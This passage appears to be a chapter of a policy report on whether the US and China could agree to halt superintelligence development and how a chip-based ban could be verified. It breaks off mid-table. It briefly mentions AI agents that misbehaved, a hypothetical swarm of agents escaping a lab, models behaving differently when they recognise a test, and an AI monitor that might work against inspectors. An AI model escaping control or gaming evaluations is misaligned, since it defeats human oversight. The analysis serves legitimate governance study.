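Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month he said he was reluctant to add safety rules because he wanted to preserve American leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies to be accountable for what they build but thinks they must stay ahead of China. After meeting Chinese leaders in November, he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

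In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

The objections to one country stopping alone are serious. A government with much more capable AI than anyone else might be able to break into its rivals' military networks or design weapons they couldn't match. China's largest companies are also openly ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced plans to work toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

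However, Johnson's argument is an objection to stopping alone, so it doesn't apply to a moratorium that China has joined and is keeping. Vance framed the problem better by asking what China would do. Trump's remark also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. American leaders talk as though the lower risks in the two-country example are the true ones. Better evidence about China's intentions couldn't settle whether they're right, because that depends on how dangerous superintelligence is.

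Many people in China suspect that this debate is a trick. Qi (2026) collects their views in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, says that American companies want everybody else to slow down because they are finding it harder to stay ahead. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the warnings about runaway AI an excuse for companies whose enormous investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi thinks Americans assume that other countries would do to them what they would do to other countries.

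The suspicion has some basis. Amodei, the most prominent American advocate of slowing down, also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. A plan that slows both countries while one restricts the other's supplies doesn't look very neutral from Beijing. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was too strong, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training. But that brief pause didn't show how American companies would behave if China caught up.

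The Chinese government's own position is harder to read. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the American calls for a slowdown by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. He rejected the way Americans had framed the issue, but his statement doesn't show how China would respond to a formal offer in which both countries accepted the same limits and the United States relaxed some of its controls. The Trump administration hasn't made such an offer, so confident claims that China would refuse are guesses.

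### Whether the United States could afford to slow down

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow its AI development without waiting for China to do the same. For example, companies might cap the computing power they use for research, while people continued to use AI as widely as they liked.

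On this account, America's lead in research is only a few months, and it would disappear at once if Chinese developers distilled American models or spies stole the models' parameters. America's advantage in computing power is more durable. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and China could not close that gap quickly because it would have to build or buy enormous numbers of advanced chips.

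Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is smaller because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The American company could match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

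The United States could also run far more copies of its models than China could. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses 0.5 units for research, it has 0.5 left for running models. If American companies together also use 0.5 units for research, they have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much as China. Parrack thinks this would let the United States field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

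Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to accidents and forced pauses, and it has had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved. A steadier company might get just as far in the same time. Slowing down would also give American companies time to protect their models from spies, and their lead in research isn't worth much without that protection.

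Parrack's argument is a good answer to people who treat every lost month as a disaster, but it is much less useful as an argument for a halt. If American companies stopped improving their models while Chinese companies continued, America's extra compute would eventually be running inferior models, and running more copies of them would not make up for the difference. The argument works only while the two countries' models remain roughly comparable.

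It also assumes that the advantage in compute will last. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and China is trying to make more of its own, although Bessent thinks its chipmakers are many years behind. If a Chinese company found an algorithm that needed a tenth of the compute and kept it secret, that would more than cancel a nine-to-one disadvantage. And if AI models soon automate most AI research, a small lead might grow so quickly that the slower country never caught up. Parrack starts from the view that pacing is desirable for safety, so these objections are about its downsides.

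If the United States can slow down and still stay ahead, as Parrack's figures suggest, China might conclude that a deal in which both countries slow by the same proportion would leave it behind for as long as the deal lasted.

### Offering China a reason to agree

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious target is the chip trade, because the United States and its allies control much of the equipment and expertise needed to make the best chips.

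A threat like this could change a prisoner's dilemma so that both sides prefer to cooperate. In the lower-risk version of the two-country example, China could expect 75 from building alone and 50 from a mutual halt. If losing access to chips and markets lowered the value of building alone by 30, it would be worth 45, less than a mutual halt. The United States would need a comparable reason to keep its side of the bargain. Otherwise, China would be giving up its best chance of catching up with only a promise that the United States would stop too.

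One difficulty is that the United States has already restricted China's access to advanced chips for years without offering such a deal. In the week of the November summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centers that Chinese organizations rent. A threat to impose restrictions is weak if most of them already exist. An offer to lift them might be more persuasive, but any chips China received would also help it if it later broke the agreement. American politicians of both parties have called the controls essential to national security, so Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that Congress would let a president trade them away.

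Pressure also encourages China to become self-sufficient. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a license, because they are trying to develop their own. As they make progress, the threat weakens. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that distillation could also weaken the chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers build on abilities that American companies paid to create.

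China can retaliate as well. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, missiles and much of the equipment in a chip factory. When it restricted exports in 2025, American carmakers soon ran short and both governments returned to negotiations. A threat of throttling could therefore end with each country damaging the other's industry and neither slowing its AI research.

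Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that successful throttling also carries a risk, because it widens the gap between the countries and a laggard that falls further behind has more reason to take chances. With equal rivals, a mutual pause was possible once *C* reached 1.6, but when the leader had an 80 percent chance of winning, the laggard wouldn't join unless *C* reached 3.1. This is an argument for threatening to throttle a rival while hoping never to have to do it.

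Goldstein and Salib are nevertheless right that an agreement has to leave China better off, by its own reckoning, than refusing would. Threats are one way to do this. The United States could also offer to share the benefits of safe systems or to let China's compute grow toward the American level during the agreement, though both offers would be hard to sell to American voters. If Chinese leaders became as frightened of losing control of AI as some American executives are, they would need much less persuading.

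### The talks between Trump and Xi

In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss AI regularly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to open a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose very little.

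The leaders met again in Washington in late September, two weeks after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Xi said that people should ensure AI is "always under human control". He and Trump set up a permanent dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each government would have to disclose.

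The United States and China did not publicly agree on what to call their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version of the same sentence mentions only an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so a dialogue with that name may have nothing to do with systems that greatly exceed human ability.

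China's government called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together" because both have told their people how much AI matters in global competition.

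The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two governments. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

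At their third meeting of the year, on November 19 in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Any agreement to limit superintelligence would need a specific definition of it. Trump said the two leaders had discussed the subject with great interest but hadn't gone into a specific definition.

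The clearest result, as Bessent described it, was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations by itself. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the new agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

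A promise to keep people in charge of weapons is modest. Both countries can honor it and still train models as fast as they like, so it wouldn't make either fall behind. It also wouldn't have prevented the attacks of July 2026, which had nothing to do with the military.

The incident channel may turn out to be more useful for a future moratorium. If a swarm of agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and Beijing told Washington what had happened, American officials would learn that China faced the danger too, and they would be less likely to mistake the agents' attack for a deliberate Chinese one. In the two-country example, a race is hard to avoid when only one government is frightened, and honest reports of accidents are among the few things that could frighten both. But a government that admits an accident also reveals what its models can do, so each may be tempted to report only what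 the other has already noticed.

The talks so far resemble the opening stages of the MIRI researchers' plan, but they haven't reached negotiations on limits. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

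## Whether a ban could be verified and enforced

A government that stopped work on superintelligence would want to check that its rivals had stopped too. Most proposals would do this by counting AI chips, because the chips are expensive and specialized, and almost all of them come from a few factories. A new training method is harder to track, since it can fit on a page and leave no physical trace.

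### Why chips are the usual point of control

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make the fast memory that these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and they expect this to stay true for some years. If governments lost track of new chips, they could stop production at these few companies.

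Taiwan is an awkward place for the main control point, since China claims the island and most governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues think Taiwan's nuclear inspections suggest a solution. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

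Training a frontier model has also required large buildings and a lot of electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had $7 billion worth of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. A site like that would be hard to hide. But a ban would depend on finding even the smallest sites that could do the forbidden work, and those may be much smaller than Colossus.

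### Counting the chips

A chip register would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, so officials would notice if a shipment never arrived. It would not cover chips sold before it began, and no worldwide register exists yet. The closest substitute is a public count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten use this count to estimate how many chips could be missing. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

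Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Just 15 percent of the chips were in buildings that Epoch AI had identified, although it was looking only for large sites.

Smugglers evade existing controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite American export controls, they brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. This isn't a fair test of a treaty, because China never agreed to the export controls and had no reason to help enforce them. But if China joined a treaty and wanted to cheat, smuggled chips would be the easiest to leave off its declaration, since honest sales records don't show who has them.

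The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group expects the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

If the world has 20.2 million chips, the other 1.5 percent comes to about 300,000. If each matched an H100 and ran at half its top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days. But a secret project would need many experiments as well as one big training run, and the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself.

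### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data center is, they could install cameras to detect tampering and measure its power use and network traffic, which can help distinguish training a model from running one. They could also check a developer's account of its work by repeating parts of the training. The developer would hand over its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors would rerun a few intervals, chosen at random, to see whether they got the same result.

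They wouldn't need to repeat much. If a developer has falsified a fraction *x* of the intervals and inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of a developer's training records are false, rerunning the training described in 60 of them, chosen at random, gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching the developer. This method can't detect training that the developer left out of its records, so inspectors would also have to account for everything its chips did.

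Developers would worry that inspectors might steal their methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, suggests installing special verification hardware and building a data center that both sides have checked, where computers could compare results without revealing the secrets behind them. It estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. IFP, an American think tank, also recommends building a fully verifiable data center. Until such methods are ready, inspectors would need much more intrusive access or have to turn off chips whose work they couldn't verify.

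Chipmakers could build some of the checks into the chips. A chip could show roughly where it was by how quickly it answered signals from computers in known locations, or it could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its license. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommends kill switches and compares them to emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. But according to the book's supplement, a kill switch doesn't solve the problem alone, because people might get no warning or might not respond to one.

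Older chips may lack these features, and owners could refuse to install new software on them. A government with good engineers might find a way around the features. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, discusses the related idea of making chips run only approved models. The closest precedent he finds is the software meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record.

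### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites can search for data centers without anybody's permission. Cooling equipment is the best clue, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A building of about 2,000 square meters could hold 10,000 H100s, but it would need cooling towers or chillers that look far too large for a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

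For each size, the table gives their description and the time that many H100s would take to perform 10^26 operations at half of top speed.

| H100s | Power | What a satellite could see | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling equipment | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW or a little more | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 8 months |
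| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 6 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 64 years |

A site of 10,000 H100s is thus close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find, but it may still be large enough to matter. At half its top speed, it would need a little over two days to perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for a training run.

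The limit will also get worse as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about ten times as much computing power after five years, with no change in its cooling towers.

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social impact of AI at Stanford, objects to relying on satellites at all because a large data center might be streaming films or mining bitcoin. That is a good reason not to punish anyone based on a photograph. But satellites are only needed to locate sites for inspection, and an inspector inside the building can find out what the chips are doing.

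Electricity records could also narrow the search, if utilities shared them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which may be too low. Inspectors could visit all of these, along with the smelters and paper mills that use power just as steadily, but not the millions of businesses that use 0.1 MW. Utility records would also miss a site that generated its own power, and some naval reactors could supply a data center with 100,000 H100s.

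A government that tried to hide a data center would do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could put 100,000 H100-equivalents in the sea, but only under demanding conditions. An ordinary industrial building would be a simpler hiding place, because deliveries and staff wouldn't attract attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialized data center parts, since anyone who had smuggled the chips would still need those parts.

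Another way to hide the work is to spread it over many small sites. MIRI's original draft covered any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a cheat could have placed smaller groups in thousands of buildings and connected them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this method. As a result, MIRI added a limit on the total memory of the chips at each site. This would nearly double the cheat's costs and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands, each with technicians coming and going. These figures extrapolate from smaller experiments, and better ways of training over slow connections could make the method more practical.

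Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a secret project. Scher notes that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could copy this almost immediately. If 200 people know about a hidden data center and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret for years, so 1 percent may be much too high in a country where whistleblowers fear for their families.

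### When a country breaks the rules openly

Detection is useful only if other governments can respond in time. A country that kept its chips in monitored data centers could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. With 100,000 H100s it could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, less time than governments usually need to agree on sanctions.

Scher and colleagues accept that this is a weakness of their draft. They say that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would lose the AI they already use, so the draft allows the chips to remain and relies on good monitoring and political will. Licenses built into the chips would offer a compromise if they were hard to remove, because the chips would soon stop working in a country that expelled the inspectors.

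A treaty also can't make anyone willing to enforce it. The draft treaty allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes, but a threat to bomb data centers in a country with nuclear weapons isn't very credible. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether inspectors could detect a violation, not what response would deter one. The best deterrent against a great power may be the prospect that its rivals would resume training too. That would deter a country only if it expected to be worse off in a race than under the agreement.

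### How better methods wear away a limit on compute

Better methods help developers who obey a cap on compute just as they help a hidden project, so the formula given earlier for such a project applies here too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, developers who keep to a cap at one hundredth of today's level will match today's abilities after

ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

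*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts *g* at about 6. MIRI's draft relies on an older estimate of 3. The table adds a third rate, 1.5, to show what would happen if a ban slowed research sharply. Its last column gives the time until work that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000, making it about ten times easier to hide.

| *g* | How long the cap lasts | Time until 10,000 chips can do the work of 100,000 |
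|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 5.7 years |

If superintelligence requires much more than today's abilities, the cap would delay it for longer than this. A higher cap would fail sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit only training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, although both would require licenses for runs above 10^25. At *g* = 3, a cap of 10^27 would fail about six years earlier than MIRI's.

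The yearly rates could fall under a ban, because research itself uses a lot of compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many that work in a small model fail in a large one. Scher cites a study which found that the benefits of several of the most important improvements vary with scale, so a team with few chips might never discover their value. He also guesses that outlawing the research would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level.

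Reducing *g* from 6 to 1.5 would mean slowing progress to less than a quarter of its present speed, from about 2.6 doublings in the efficiency of methods per year to about 0.6. That seems possible if Scher's guess is right, but a few talented people with good AI assistants might keep up more of the present speed than you would expect from so small a group.

Other evidence suggests that a limit on chips wouldn't slow research enough by itself. Scher describes an investigation that found researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 without monitoring.

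Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If a dangerous ability required 100 times the compute that a cap allowed, another improvement of that size would reduce the requirement to about 14 times the cap. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that monitoring large data centers would be pointless.

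Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so their draft restricts research as well as chips.

### How governments could police research

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research but doesn't specify which research to forbid. Many are already used in other fields. American nuclear plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can interview staff, and members can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none ever has. Treaty officials could use the interviews and auditors in MIRI's draft, and could also run sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project.

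Inspectors could detect secret research by looking for its results. A team might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more chips to take full advantage of it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run at a monitored data center, an unfamiliar method would reveal the secret research. This wouldn't catch a team with its own large, hidden data center.

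Scher thinks automated review would be the best way to watch known AI companies. An AI system would read their code and alert a human inspector only if it found something suspicious, which would protect most trade secrets. But the companies might fool it, and inspectors would have to be sure the system wasn't working against them.

Even an accurate monitoring system could cause a lot of trouble for innocent people. Suppose it reviews 100,000 projects a year, of which 10 are illegal, and it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Inspectors would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but when violations are rare, false alarms will usually outnumber them.

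Enforcing a ban would seriously harm open science. Computer scientists often publish their code while they are still working on it, so that anyone can test and improve it. Under Scher's proposals, people in high-risk fields might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing them. Reviewers would face hard decisions because a way to train a medical model more cheaply might also work for a general-purpose one. Safety research raises the same problem. For example, training models on people's judgments of their answers began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into popular products.

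Scientists in other fields could carry on as before, and Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI would be negligible. Within AI, though, reviewers would probably be as cautious as other regulators and reject some harmless work. Outside researchers would also have fewer chances to find mistakes in the work that went ahead.

AI models that can do research make enforcement even harder. A secret project once needed experts, who might tell a friend about it or report it for a reward. If a model can replace most of them, the project needs little more than chips and a copy of the model. Interviews and whistleblowers then become less useful, and finding hidden chips becomes more important.

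### Banning something that nobody has built

Jerry Kaplan's main objection is that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, and that no test can separate a superintelligent system from today's AI or identify the research that leads to one. To be sure of preventing superintelligence, a government would therefore have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale.

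When asked to define superintelligence, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who favors a ban, told Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), "I don't think there's one standard." He offered his own definition, a system better than any human at every cognitive task, but an inspector couldn't use it to decide whether a training run should begin.

But a law can forbid things that don't exist yet. In 1995 governments agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent, though they note that its wording wouldn't stop somebody from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. Lasers were easier to ban because governments could define the forbidden weapon by its purpose, whereas developers might create superintelligence while trying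 to build something else, such as a better translator.

Advocates of a ban would solve the problem of measurement with proxies, which inspectors can measure in place of what they care about. Drunk-driving laws, for example, have police measure alcohol because it is easier to measure than a driver's ability to control the car, and the two are usually related. The legal limit still rules out some people who could drive safely and allows some who can't.

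Compute is a convenient proxy for a model's danger because an inspector can estimate it before training starts. But it becomes less accurate as methods improve, and a cap low enough to be safe would forbid many harmless models. Tests of a model's abilities measure that danger more directly, but a developer can't run them until the model exists, and by then it may be too late. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Scher says that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so a poor score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

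Using both a compute limit and capability tests would be better than relying on either. The limit could stop the largest training runs in advance, and the tests could reveal when smaller models were becoming too capable, so governments would know to lower the limit. Jerry Kaplan is right that this would also restrict some research with no connection to superintelligence. He prefers to regulate harmful uses of AI, but that policy is effective against superintelligence only if he is also right that AI systems will never pursue goals that nobody gave them.

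### Whether enforcement requires a surveillance state

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark describes two futures in which people prevent superintelligence from ever being built. In "1984", named after George Orwell's novel, a human-run surveillance state permanently bans the research. In "reversion", people give up modern technology and return to a simpler life, like that of the Amish. Hardly anyone would choose either future, so the scenarios illustrate the objection to a ban.

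Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another supplement to their book, that a ban introduced now needn't affect ordinary people any more than controls on nuclear weapons do, because most people don't run huge data centers or own dozens of AI chips. Existing chatbots could stay available, and under the draft treaty even someone with 16 H100 chips wouldn't have to declare them.

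This is a good answer as far as chips are concerned. Governments already inspect factories and power plants without becoming dictatorships, and data centers are no more private. "Reversion" is even further from what MIRI wants, because a limit on training large models would not affect electricity, medicine or most computing.

The reply is weaker for restrictions on research. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier. Monitoring 40,000 of them would affect about one person in 200,000 worldwide, but it could change those people's lives a great deal. The measures he lists include software that monitors researchers' work computers, secure offices where they can't bring their own phones, and lie detector tests, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable. He warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression.

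Because existing models can help with AI research, he suggests scanning people's conversations with them to prevent their use for forbidden work. Companies already scan conversations for other kinds of misuse, but under a ban they might have to prove to foreign inspectors that they were checking every conversation, including those of people who do no AI research and use a chatbot to discuss their health or marriage. Automated scanning that reports only forbidden research would be less intrusive than having officials read the conversations, though a government could later extend the scanning to other subjects.

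Safeguards could reduce the danger. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the consent of the country concerned, might have to approve each search warrant. Courts and journalists could expose abuses in a democracy, but they would offer little protection in countries where the government controls them, which a worldwide ban would also have to cover.

The amount of surveillance needed also depends on how long the ban has to last. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years. They would prevent this by restricting research now. Alexander doubts that governments could stop the improvement completely without slowing economic progress in general or taking measures that look authoritarian. Plan A therefore allows slower progress under joint supervision and aims to finish the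 most important safety work within a decade or two, before a dangerous project could run on a few scattered computers.

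## What a halt would cost and what it would be for

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, a halt that delayed it by a year would deprive roughly 60 million people of their chance of being saved. This is the most serious harm that critics attribute to a halt. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would do these things and that nothing weaker could.

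### Which benefits a halt would delay

A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice much less than abandoning all AI research, because people would lose only the benefits that require a superintelligence. Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre's case for building tools instead of AGI, claims that such tools can provide almost everything people want. Aguirre also expects the economic cost to be modest, because companies that couldn't make their models bigger would spend the money on making smaller ones better and more specialized. Carlsmith likes the idea of building tools instead of AGI but guesses that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

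They could both be right about different benefits. Better translation clearly doesn't require a superintelligence, but nobody knows whether reversing aging does. How much a halt would sacrifice also depends on where a law sets the limit, since one as low as MIRI's would rule out many harmless models.

A halt could also leave people less protected against other disasters. A safe superintelligence might help governments avoid wars and stop engineered plagues, and a ban on superintelligence would delay that help even if it allowed every kind of AI tool. But AI is also making some of these disasters more likely, for instance by helping people learn to make biological weapons, and a halt would slow the growth of that danger.

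The remaining cost, an advantage for any rival that ignores the halt, depends on who joins it.

### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has studied the losses from delay for more than twenty years. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to favor great haste. If people eventually settle the nearby galaxies, with ten billion of them around an average star, each second of delay prevents more than ten trillion people from ever living.

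In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

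This argument counts people who don't exist yet. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who cares only about people already alive would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that second case. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now raises life expectancy when

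(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. It is therefore relevant to the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, but not to a moratorium. For a moratorium, Bostrom uses a model in which waiting makes superintelligence safer. The risk starts at *p* and shrinks at a rate *r*, while people die at a rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. The best time to wait is

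*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and a little over nine years when it starts at 50 percent.

In the model, the best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because the progress isn't worth waiting for. If research makes no progress, it is best to launch immediately, even at a 95 percent risk of extinction. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay. A discount rate of 3 percent a year raises it from eight months to 2.6 years, but if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

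The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's argument appalling. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying soon in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble.

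Bostrom can reply that he never claimed to have settled the matter. In the opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that finding the best date, all things considered, would mean weighing other important factors. He also acknowledges that people disagree about the date partly because their circumstances differ. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has much less reason to wait than a healthy teenager.

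### Whether to wait another year

Carlsmith starts from the current death rate of about 60 million a year among 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent. If a safe superintelligence would end these deaths, and only people now alive count, then a year's delay saves lives on balance when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For example, if an extra year of research would lower the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, about 814 of every 1,000 people could expect to survive both the wait and the launch, compared with 800 for a launch today.

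The table shows the results of repeating this test each year until waiting is no longer worthwhile, assuming that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk annually.

| What a year's delay costs | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
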